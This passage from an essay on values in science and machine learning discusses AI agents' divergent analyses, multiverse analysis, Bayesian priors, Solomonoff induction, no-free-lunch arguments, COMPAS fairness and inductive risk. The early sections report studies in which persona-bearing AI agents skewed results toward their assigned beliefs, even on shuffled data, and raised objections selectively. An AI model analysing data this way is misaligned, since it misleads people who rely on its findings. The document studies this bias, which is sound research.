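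Some of the variation between analyses is random. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models produce different analyses when run again with identical settings. Other differences come from stable habits. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and asked how six features of the market had changed. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that measured it in shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both answers can be true, because the price of a share in the fund rose. The disagreement disappears if the question specifies which measure of volume to use.

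The agents' results on market efficiency are harder to reconcile. A market is efficient, roughly, if past price movements don't help to predict the next one. Many agents measured this by the correlation between successive movements, and the median trend was +1.6% a year if they ignored the sign of the correlation and −0.6% if they kept it. A purely factual argument supports ignoring the sign, because prices that tend to reverse are as predictable as prices that tend to keep moving in the same direction. But 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose correlation measures, while every agent on Claude Opus chose a different measure, the variance ratio.

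Agents can agree because they share a habit, even when the data allow more than one answer. When Gao and Xiao repeated the experiment with 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, and the middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who consulted only the OpenAI agents would have seen near agreement on a question that still had two answers. The Claude agents had a shared habit too, as they all fitted a trend line and none used the method of relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen for a similar task.

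Written reviews by other agents left the spread in results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports led many of them to converge, but largely through copying. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

### The forks in one analysis

The immigration question shows where such choices arise. An analyst has to settle at least the following points, which statisticians call forks.

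| Fork | Options | Could the data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Support for pensions, health care, jobs or another policy, or an average | Partly: they show whether the answers move together, but not which policy the question is about |
| Immigration | Immigrants as a share of the population (stock), or the recent change in that share (flow) | No: these are two questions |
| Exclusions | All countries and survey years, or only some | Partly: they show whether one country drives the result, but not which countries the hypothesis covers |
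| Controls | Whether to adjust for unemployment, income and so on | Mostly not: it depends on what causes what |
| Country differences | Compare countries with one another, or each with itself over time | Partly: they show that countries differ, but not why |
| Model form | Treat answers as numbers, as ordered categories or as yes and no | Mostly: one can test which form better predicts answers held back from the analysis |
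| Margin of error | Treat respondents as independent, or as grouped by country | Mostly: they show how far people in one country resemble each other |

An analyst estimating how immigration affects support for social spending has to decide whether to control for unemployment. If high unemployment both keeps immigrants away and makes people want more social spending, the analyst should control for it. If immigration itself changes unemployment, which then changes opinion, controlling for unemployment removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure. Survey data can contain the same correlations in both cases, so the analyst needs other evidence or background knowledge to decide.

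Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, had AI agents make these choices and kept 4,392 analyses that passed a methodological review. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The choice between stock and flow mattered most. With other choices equal, using flow multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 5.3, while using stock cut them to about a ninth. Given only the lists of choices behind one positive and one negative analysis, a program could tell which was which 92% of the time. The choices therefore determine much more of the outcome than the 2.6% in the human study suggests, at least for agents and for the sign of the estimate.

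Two of the agents got almost the same negative estimate from a simple comparison across countries. One, with a persona opposed to immigration, took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The other, with a persona in favour of immigration, attributed it to lasting differences between countries and decided to study changes within each country instead. This objection is standard and reasonable. Adjusting for country also did not favour the agent's side on the whole, since it made a positive conclusion somewhat less likely across all 4,392 analyses. The agent was biased because it raised the objection only when the result was unwelcome.

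### Values, ignorance or noise

The spread of results could come from the analysts' values, or from ignorance, noise and poor method. If it were only noise, the results should not line up with what the analysts believe or want. Miao and colleagues tested this by giving AI agents opposing beliefs and no instruction to favour a result. All were given the same request to analyse the data rigorously. On each of four questions, 20 agents held each belief. Each agent tried 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

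On immigration, the two camps reported estimates that differed in the direction of their beliefs. Their results were nearly identical at first, diverged over the ten rounds, and diverged further when the camps chose what to report. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with opinion, which made the correct answer zero. The camps' estimates still differed by 0.008, a gap that no fact about immigration could have produced. With the real data, the gap was 0.020.

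Bertran and colleagues found a much weaker effect of belief. Their doubting and confident agents differed only modestly, and large shifts appeared only when the prompt told agents to search for support. The effect may have been larger in Miao and colleagues' study because their agents had to try 100 models and pick one, which gave beliefs many chances to affect the result. Bertran and colleagues also fixed the quantity in advance, but this does not seem to explain the discrepancy, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they did the same.

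The evidence on whether human analysts' attitudes affect their results is disputed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between the teams' results and their attitudes to immigration, but Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, found one in the same 1,253 models. They argued that the earlier analysis had hidden the link by adjusting for the teams' choices of method, through which attitudes affected results. Five of those choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the results of teams for and against immigration. Other participants, who did not know whose models they were judging, rated both groups' work below that of moderate teams, which suggests that teams with strong views used poorer methods.

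However, the camps' raw averages differ little, and the gap becomes large only after adjusting for the researchers' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, report that the way disciplines were coded effectively excluded four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant when those teams are included. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, adds that the critics ran 84 models and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reject the criticism and note that they had already acknowledged their small sample. The original finding is too fragile to show that political views explain the spread in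 human analysts' results.

Even a firm correlation would show only that views can cause or motivate a choice, not that the choice needs a value to justify it. The agents that found an effect in shuffled data made a mistake by purely epistemic standards, and removing their personas would remove that cause of it. Most of the remaining forks in the table seem to come from ambiguity or ignorance. Stock and flow are separate questions that should be answered separately, and the right controls depend on causes that analysts cannot learn from the surveys. Values become hard to avoid when someone wants a single answer to the ambiguous question, because the analyst then has to decide which version matters most to that person. How strong the evidence must be for a verdict also depends on how harmful an error would be.

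### Reporting every defensible analysis

An analyst could report the results of all the defensible analyses together instead of choosing one. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. It used to take months of work, but Gao and Xiao built a system of AI agents that does it for between $28 and $96 a paper. One agent lists the options for each analytic decision, and another rates them as valid, questionable or invalid before anyone sees a result. The system then runs a selection of combinations. Gao and Xiao applied it to ten published management, finance and economics papers. For two of the papers, no valid analysis supported the published conclusion with statistical significance. The most robust single finding had statistically significant support from 78% of the valid analyses.

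This helps anyone who wants only the facts, because "the estimate is negative with stock and positive with flow" can be true whatever the reader's politics. But somebody has to decide which analyses are defensible. Of the 1,857 options in the ten papers, the rating agent accepted 952, questioned 624 and rejected 281. In three papers it rejected a choice behind the headline result. Some rejections have a sound factual basis. One paper, for example, selected its cases by something that the policy under study might itself have changed. Other judgments are less clear. Miao and colleagues asked experts whether 40 of their agents' analyses contained a major error. A majority of the three reviewers passed 31, but agreement between individual reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers hundreds of papers,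 relied on a single AI auditor for each and acknowledges that another might have produced a different list.

Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" that measures how unusual a reported result is among the results of analyses someone might have run. It is twice the share of analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. If 15 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. This share depends on the weight each kind of analysis gets, meaning how often it appears in the collection, and Miao and colleagues state that the m-value is always relative to a chosen distribution.

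Suppose that every analysis using the stock of immigrants gives a negative result and every analysis using the flow gives a positive one. With one source of figures for each, half of the results are negative. If the analyst adds two more sources for stock, three-quarters are negative, although the analyst has learned nothing new about immigration. Gao and Xiao acknowledge the same limit in their own measure, which counts each analysis once, however similar it is to others. The share of analyses that support a claim is also not the probability that the claim is true, since a hundred analyses can repeat one mistaken assumption. To turn the share into a probability, somebody has to decide how much trust each analysis deserved before it was run.

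## An ideal learner that only updates on evidence

Deciding how far to trust each analysis before running it is one case of a general problem. That problem is easiest to study in an imaginary machine with unlimited computing power, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis it considers and changes those probabilities only when evidence arrives. Statisticians call such a reasoner Bayesian, after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. If any machine could reason from facts alone, this one should be able to. LawZero designed Scientist AI to approximate it.

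The learner follows Bayes's rule:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Here *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is the evidence. P(*H*) is the prior, the probability the learner gives *H* before taking *E* into account. P(*E* | *H*) is the probability of *E* if *H* is true, and P(*E*) is the average of that probability over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, P(*H* | *E*), is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. The rule determines how to calculate the posterior from the prior, but it does not supply the first prior.

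Suppose a new sleeping pill works for the first three people who take it, and the learner has to forecast whether it will work for a fourth. The hypotheses are the possible values of the pill's success rate. Statisticians often use a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, which affects the forecast as if the learner had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the learner's probability that the next trial will succeed is (*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

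| Prior | Forecast after 3 successes in 3 trials | Forecast after 300 successes in 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.80 | 0.997 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.875 | 0.998 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.31 | 0.97 |

All three learners apply the rule correctly to the same evidence, yet after three trials two of them expect the pill to work and one expects it to fail. Earlier data may give a factual reason to favour one prior. If similar pills have helped about one person in ten, for example, Beta(1, 9) is a sensible prior. But interpreting that data required an earlier prior.

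Treating all possibilities as equally likely is not a neutral start either. Beta(1, 1) spreads probability evenly over the pill's success rate. Someone could instead spread it evenly over the chance that the pill works for two people in a row, which is the square of the success rate. No prior can do both, and the second choice gives Beta(2, 1) and a forecast of 0.83.

After 300 successes the forecasts nearly agree, so the choice of prior often matters little when there is plenty of data. But evidence cannot raise a probability that starts at zero. None of these learners could discover that the pill works for the first thousand people and then for nobody, because they all assume a constant success rate.

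The rule does not require a goal. The learner with the first prior would report 0.80 whether or not the report led anyone to take the pill. So the remaining question is whether facts and epistemic values could determine the prior.

### Weighting hypotheses by program length

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general prior for every prediction problem. Its advocates hope it solves the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones.

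Solomonoff's method encodes observations as a string of 0s and 1s. The hypotheses are programs for a universal computer, which can run any program. A program of *ℓ* bits gets a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To forecast the next bit, the learner adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with the string so far, then finds the share of that total from programs that continue with a 1. (The full theory also has to deal with programs that stop producing output.) As the string grows, programs that fail to reproduce it are ruled out.

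Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, uses the example of a string of ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and takes several more. Suppose these were the only two programs, with lengths of 20 and 25 bits. The shorter program would have 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the longer one, so the learner would assign a probability of 32/33, or about 0.97, to another zero.

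*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out the method's convergence guarantee in detail. If the data come from a source whose probabilities some program can compute, then with probability 1 the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. A second result limits how far the learner can fall behind any rival forecaster among its hypotheses. If the rival has weight *w*, the learner gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the rival gives it, because the learner's probability is a weighted sum that includes the rival's. If we score both with the logarithmic penalty we used for the unweighted mole classifier, but in base 2, the learner's total penalty can exceed the rival's by at most −log₂ *w*. For a rival with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, that is 100 bits, however long the sequence.

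Sterkenburg points out that this guarantee depends on giving every hypothesis in the class some weight, and that giving more weight to shorter programs adds nothing to it. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that preferring simple hypotheses leads to the truth.

The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. One could design a computer that has a short built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones" and needs a longer program to print only zeros. Swapping the two lengths in the example would lower the probability of another zero from 0.97 to 0.03. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. What counts as simple depends on which terms a language treats as basic, which is the same difficulty that the "matched" birds raised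 for similarity.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend the method by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short strings. They suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the string is always long. This would help a good deal, but it wouldn't remove the problem. If two learners use different machines, their penalties can differ by roughly the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. If that program is 1,000 bits long, one learner might do no better than a coin toss on a thousand forecasts that the other gets right. Somebody also has to choose the machine before seeing the data, because for any string, however long, and any continuation of it, there is a machine that predicts that continuation.

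The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why nobody can build this learner. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns. At each step, the program runs the predictor and writes down a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. If the predictor gives 0.7 to a 1, the program writes a 0. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence. Solomonoff's learner succeeds on all computable sequences, so it can't be computable.

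One can approximate Solomonoff's learner, for example by running only short programs for a limited time. But the approximation is itself a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it. Neth adds that two computable approximations need not converge with each other, which undermines the defence that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Sterkenburg says the advice to approximate the learner is also nearly empty, because any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of machine.

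### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems show a similar limit for learners that sort things into classes. Suppose mushrooms differ in three yes-or-no features (spots, ring and smell), which gives eight kinds. A learner has seen five kinds, all harmless, and has to label the other three as harmless or poisonous. There are 2³ = 8 possibilities for the true labels of those three. One learner expects the pattern to continue and calls all three harmless, while another calls all three poisonous.

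| Unseen kinds that are harmless | Number of labellings | Correct if the learner says "harmless" | Correct if the learner says "poisonous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over all 8 | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other learner also averages 1.5, because any label for an unseen kind is correct in four of the eight labellings. A learner that expects the pattern to continue therefore does no better on average than one that expects it to break.

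The average treats all eight labellings as equally probable, which is itself a prior. Under that prior, the labels of the first five kinds carry no information about the sixth, so a Bayesian would still give a probability of 0.5 to the sixth kind being harmless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that this assumes from the start that there is nothing to learn. A weaker form of the theorem, which doesn't need the average, is that every learner does badly in some situation. Here, that situation is the labelling opposite to the learner's predictions. This is enough to show that success on unseen cases depends on assumptions that happen to suit the situation.

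### From missing assumptions to moral values

Johnson argues in two steps that these assumptions bring social and political values with them. She begins with what the philosopher Louise Antony called "Dragnet objectivity", after an American police series whose detective wanted just the facts. No detective or scientist could work this way, because any finite set of evidence is compatible with more than one general conclusion, a problem known as underdetermination. Drawing a conclusion therefore requires assumptions that the evidence does not supply, which Johnson calls canons of inference. Her examples include Kuhn's five standards, the constraints that engineers build into a program, and Bayes's rule itself.

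Defenders of the value-free ideal can accept this step, since the ideal has always allowed epistemic values. Johnson therefore argues in her second step that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic canons from non-epistemic ones. She gives two versions of this argument, both inspired by Longino.

The justification argument concerns how people choose between canons. Kuhn's list favours consistency with accepted theories, while a feminist list that Longino compiled favours novelty, to get away from theories that have contributed to the oppression of women. On this view, the choice between the two standards is political. An engineer faces a similar choice between a simple model with a few adjustable numbers and a flexible one that can represent more variety. An engineer who is asked why simplicity is the right standard here will probably have to mention what the program is for. If the engineer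 cites another epistemic standard, someone can ask for a justification of that one too. Johnson suggests that the decision to stop giving reasons will be practical, and so will depend on non-epistemic values.

The constitutive argument holds that the canons of inference can themselves reflect values, because an inference is justified only if the world is a certain way, and people's values have shaped the world. In a society organised around men, the simplest theory may be one that treats men as the standard case, as in the Ambien trials. Johnson compares this to how a postcode can unintentionally stand in for a person's race. An engineer who aims at simplicity would then be favouring the existing social order, even if the engineer's own motives were purely epistemic.

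Johnson also argues from the consequences of errors, but she allows that a machine that only assigned probabilities might escape that argument. She thinks the two arguments about canons would still apply, since somebody has to justify the method that produces the probabilities.

One could reply to examples such as Ambien that scientists are sometimes careless, or that values matter only in politically sensitive fields. In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) tries to avoid both replies by starting from the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to every subject and every reasoner. She argues that if we assume nothing about a problem, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another. In her view, other epistemic values such as simplicity then need a justification that does not rely on accuracy, and it is hard to see what a purely epistemic one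 would be. She concludes that non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to fill the gap. In a conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, she adds that non-epistemic values remain essential even when we restrict the range of possible data, as scientists do in practice.

The first of these steps is weaker than it sounds. The claim that all hypotheses are equally accurate on average depends on treating all labellings as equally probable, and what this means depends on how the labels are described. If the labels were "harmless", "mildly poisonous" and "deadly", the probability that a new mushroom is harmless would drop from a half to a third. It is still true that some assumption is necessary, but this is just Johnson's first step, and Dotan's third step does not follow from it. Wishing that mushrooms were harmless is no reason to think that they are.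 A concern for safety can be a good reason not to eat an unfamiliar mushroom, but it does not change the probability that the mushroom is poisonous.

### Epistemic reasons for rules and assumptions

Sterkenburg replies to both arguments by separating general learning rules from the assumptions a learner adds for a particular subject. He argues that the rules can have an epistemic justification. One argument for representing beliefs as probabilities is that anyone who doesn't will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.20 and together pay $1. Other arguments show that beliefs which break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be, and similar arguments support Bayes's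 rule as the way to change beliefs.

Philosophers developed these arguments without any particular social problem in mind, and an engineer can rely on them in any society. For Bayes's rule, this seems a good answer to the justification argument. Sterkenburg acknowledges that this answer is not conclusive, because avoiding losing bets looks like a practical aim, and the arguments from accuracy require choosing how to measure accuracy.

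He finds a similar justification for the basic rule behind most classifiers, which is to take a set of candidate classifiers and pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Suppose the set contains *K* candidates, and the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source. A standard result is that

*n* = (2/*ε*²) ln(2*K*/*δ*)

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, that the chosen classifier's error rate is within *ε* of the best in the set. With a thousand candidates, and *ε* and *δ* both equal to 0.05, about 8,500 examples are enough. If the set contained every possible rule for twenty yes-or-no features, the formula would require about 580 million examples, although only about a million different inputs exist. A limited set of candidates is therefore a condition of the guarantee. On Sterkenburg's account, an engineer who keeps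 the set small is pursuing accuracy, and does not need simplicity as a separate value.

The guarantee covers only the comparison with other candidates in the set, and all of them might be bad. Whether any are good depends on assumptions about the subject, which can be honest beliefs about how the world is. Sterkenburg adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton. The crystallographer René Just Haüy held that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. A learner with high confidence in this principle can examine one sample of a salt and conclude that other samples very probably have the same form. The engineer includes the principle because they think it is true. It is also open to correction, since calcium carbonate, for example, crystallises as both calcite and aragonite.

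Someone can still ask what justifies the belief in Haüy's principle, and then what justifies that answer. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no such chain ends in a foundation that would convince a determined sceptic. Sterkenburg accepts this for the sake of argument and points out that moral values cannot provide the missing foundation either, since that would solve Hume's problem. He also questions the claim that someone must make a practical decision to stop giving reasons, because it depends on a particular theory of what justification requires.

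His reply addresses the constitutive argument less directly, but the distinction between causes and reasons helps here. Suppose women earn less than men because employers discriminate against them. A learner that predicts lower wages for women will be accurate, and people's values are one cause of its accuracy. But the reason for the prediction is the pattern in the wages, and someone who deplores that pattern has the same reason to expect it next year. An employer who used the prediction to set salaries would be making a further, moral choice.

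It therefore seems safe to conclude that an ideal learner must start from assumptions the evidence does not supply. But underdetermination does not imply that those assumptions must rest on moral or political values. A "gruesome" reference machine, for example, gives strange predictions but does not obviously reflect any political values.

### What changes in a real design

Sterkenburg uses LeCun's digit reader to show why non-epistemic judgements inevitably enter a real design alongside epistemic ones. The designers knew that digits consist of local features such as strokes, that a detector for a feature is useful anywhere in the image, and that a slightly shifted 4 is still a 4. They built this knowledge into the network by applying the same small detectors across the whole image. This also left fewer independently adjustable numbers, which the designers said made correct generalisation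 more likely.

But knowledge of digits did not determine the rest of the design. The designers had to choose a mathematical function for the network's units, a range for its random starting values, and a training procedure that only approximately minimizes error. They chose partly for convenience, and other choices might have been just as accurate. Bayesian statisticians similarly often pick a standard prior because it makes the calculation feasible. Even the assumption that examples are independent and come from one source, on which the guarantee for classifiers depends, is popular partly because it simplifies the mathematics.

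Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as moral and social values. The difference matters because choosing a mathematical function for the network's units does not obviously favour anybody. These examples show that epistemic reasons do not determine the whole design. That is a weaker conclusion than Johnson's, which is that the design depends on social and political values.

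He also doubts that the design of a learning algorithm can be separated from decisions about what the system is for, and moral values more plausibly enter here. The designers took their images from mail passing through the Buffalo, New York, post office and found that the network failed on handwriting styles missing from the training set. Suppose a small network could learn to read either plain sevens or the crossed sevens common in Europe, but not both. Minimising total mistakes would favour whichever style was more common in Buffalo, and letters from people who write the other style would go astray more often. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and facts about handwriting do not settle the question.

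An unlimited learner could learn both styles, so it would not face this choice. But Putnam's argument applies to every machine that anyone could build, so even a very large one will miss some patterns, and moral values can still matter in its design. Designers can often choose what to leave out on factual grounds, by keeping the patterns they expect the machine to encounter. They need a further standard when two patterns both occur, the machine cannot learn both, and its mistakes would affect different people depending on which one it misses.

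## A risk score for reoffending and the cost of errors

Judges across the United States have used the program COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. A defendant may be jailed needlessly if the program wrongly predicts that he will commit another crime, and someone else may get hurt if it wrongly predicts that he won't. The best-known study of COMPAS is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which the American news organisation ProPublica published in 2016.

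COMPAS gave each defendant awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court. It labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), derived the scores from 137 questions but, according to ProPublica, kept the calculations secret. COMPAS shows no sign of having a goal. Like the digit reader, it would have given the same output whatever anyone did with it afterwards.

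ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with their criminal records over the next two years and counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. The percentages below are calculated from its counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| Had a medium or high score, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
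| Had a low score, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score, and three times as likely to have a high score.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the last row of the table. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

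### Two standards that conflict

Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because it sorted black and white defendants correctly at roughly the same rate. ProPublica answered that the test looks very different to the people it wrongly classifies as future criminals. Both sides had the numbers right. A judge who sees a medium or high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. That likelihood was nearly the same for both groups, at 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Defendants who are not going to reoffend care about their chance of getting such a score anyway, which was 45% if they were black and 23% if they were white.

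One might hope for a better program that satisfies both standards. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this is generally impossible when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose that a fraction *b* of a group reoffends, that the program flags a fraction *s* of those who will, and that a fraction *v* of the people it flags do reoffend. The program then rightly flags a share *bs* of the group. For each person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − *v*)/*v* others. Dividing by the share of the group that does not reoffend gives

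false positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *s*.

If *v* and *s* are the same for two groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ. For example, a program might flag 65% of future reoffenders in each group and be right about 60% of the people it flags. Its false positive rate would then be 43% in a group where half reoffend and 29% in a group where 40% do. The gap closes only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never flags anyone wrongly. Johnson points out that the result is purely mathematical, so it applies equally to judges who use no program.

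A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it detains a black defendant. It would then treat two people with the same chance of reoffending differently because of their race. The data show how much of one kind of equality a court gives up to get the other, but not which it should prefer.

Johnson reads the dispute over COMPAS as a disagreement about the risks of error. Critics stress the harm of wrongly flagging black defendants, whom the justice system already burdens disproportionately. Defenders reply that judges working without it would probably be more biased. Researchers could test that claim, but they couldn't determine from a study how many people a court may wrongly jail to prevent one crime.

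### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that every scientist faces a question of this kind. Defenders of value-free science can grant the usual objections, such as that values guide the choice of topic or that scientists are only human, so Rudner considered a perfect scientist. Part of a scientist's job, he said, is to accept or reject hypotheses. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, the scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

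*Inductive risk* (Dressel, 2022) discusses one of Rudner's examples, the Manhattan Project. Before the scientists tested an atomic bomb, they had to accept that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. They needed a higher probability of being right than would satisfy a manufacturer of belt buckles. In Johnson's machine learning version, 75% accuracy is good enough for a program that recognises human shapes to switch on office lights, but the program should be nearly perfect if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians. In 1965 Carl Hempel called this risk of harm from a mistaken conclusion "inductive risk".

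Since 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas has extended the argument to earlier steps in research, holding that scientists also take inductive risks when they accept a method, a set of data or an interpretation of it. With COMPAS, one such step is using arrests as a measure of offending, as both Northpointe and ProPublica did. If the police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, even a perfect forecast of arrests would exaggerate the difference in offending. ProPublica quotes researchers who raised a similar worry about another risk score. A developer could avoid the error by calling the output "probability of arrest", but judges would still have to decide whether arrests are a good enough guide to what they want to know.

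Douglas adds that scientists speak with authority, so they have a duty to consider what will happen if people rely on a mistaken statement. Johnson thinks this applies even more strongly to machine learning, because one program can affect far more decisions than one scientist.

Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, applies the argument to the decision to accept a finished model. She compares two image classifiers built by roughly the same method. One distinguishes melanomas from healthy moles, and the other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer. The supposed link between faces and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial, and people have used similar theories to justify racism and eugenics. Sullivan concludes that the face classifier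 needs stronger evidence. The lack of independent support is already an epistemic reason for doubt, so her conclusion depends on Rudner's argument only where she treats the history of harm as a reason to demand more evidence.

Some simple algebra turns Rudner's point into a rule. Suppose a judge is deciding whether to detain a defendant who, if released, will reoffend with probability *p*. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, which here means detaining someone who would not have reoffended. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative, releasing someone who does reoffend. The expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and the expected cost of release is *p* × C_FN. Detention costs less when

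*p* > C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose one judge thinks wrongly detaining someone is as bad as wrongly releasing someone, and another thinks it is four times as bad. The first should detain defendants whose probability of reoffending is above 0.5, and the second only those above 0.8. If a defendant's probability is 0.6, the first judge would jail him and the second would release him, even though they agree on every fact about him.

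Dressel gives a more general formula that also counts the costs and benefits of correct decisions, and reduces to this one when they are zero. They probably aren't zero for detention, since a jailed person can lose his job or home even if he would have reoffended. If each kind of error costs 1 and rightly detaining someone costs 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The defendant at 0.6 is then released, even though the two errors are equally bad.

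### Leaving the decision to someone else

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. He imagined a doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to give it to a monkey. Both need to know whether the vaccine is free from active polio virus, but a mistake would be worse for the child. A scientist who declared the vaccine safe would be applying the same standard to both cases. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report the probability that the vaccine is free from active virus and let the doctor and the veterinarian each weigh the consequences.

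His advice suits COMPAS because judges can use the same score for different decisions. Suppose a court also has to decide who gets a place on a programme that helps people avoid reoffending. Offering a place to someone who doesn't need it wastes a little money, while failing to offer one may lead to a crime. If the second mistake is four times as bad, the threshold for offering a place is 0.2. The defendant at 0.6 should then get a place, and under the stricter standard for detention he should also go home. The court couldn't make both decisions from a label such as "high risk", because whoever chose the label had to choose a threshold without knowing what the decision would be.

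Northpointe's guide for practitioners divides the work in a similar way. According to Johnson, it uses COMPAS to assess a case and leaves the people handling the case to interpret the results and plan. LawZero's design for Scientist AI also sets the acceptable level of harm outside the predictor.

In practice, people may not separate estimating the risk from deciding what to do about it. Johnson cites evidence that risk scores sway judges' rulings, often in ways that increase sentencing disparities. This is a good reason to be careful about how courts use a score, but it doesn't show that calculating one requires a moral judgement.

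Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.6 is still accepting a hypothesis, that 0.6 is the right degree of confidence. That hypothesis could also be wrong, with bad consequences, so she has to decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. If she instead reports a probability for the new hypothesis, the same question arises about that report, and so on.

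Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance. Someone can be 60% confident of rain without first accepting that she is 60% confident. The philosopher Daniel Steel objects that real scientists cannot carry every uncertainty through their calculations, so they accept some data, background knowledge and statistical models as good enough. The probability they report then depends on what they accepted.

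Johnson suggests that a machine might come closer than a human scientist to simply calculating its confidence. This seems right about the machine's last step. A program can output 0.6 without first accepting any claim about that number, so the regress stops there. But the people who build and release the program still have to decide that its data and model are good enough, so Steel's objection remains.

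Dressel asks whether the argument applies even to an ideal Bayesian. His imaginary scientist knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts the advancement of science ahead of any other aim. To make a methodological choice, such as whether to use a certain climate model, she works out the expected benefits of each option for science and for the rest of the world. She gives the scientific benefits a weight *T*, between 0 and 1, and the other benefits a weight of 1 − *T*. If she sets *T* to 1, she can still reach a decision. Rudner was therefore wrong if he meant that a perfect scientist cannot avoid using moral values.

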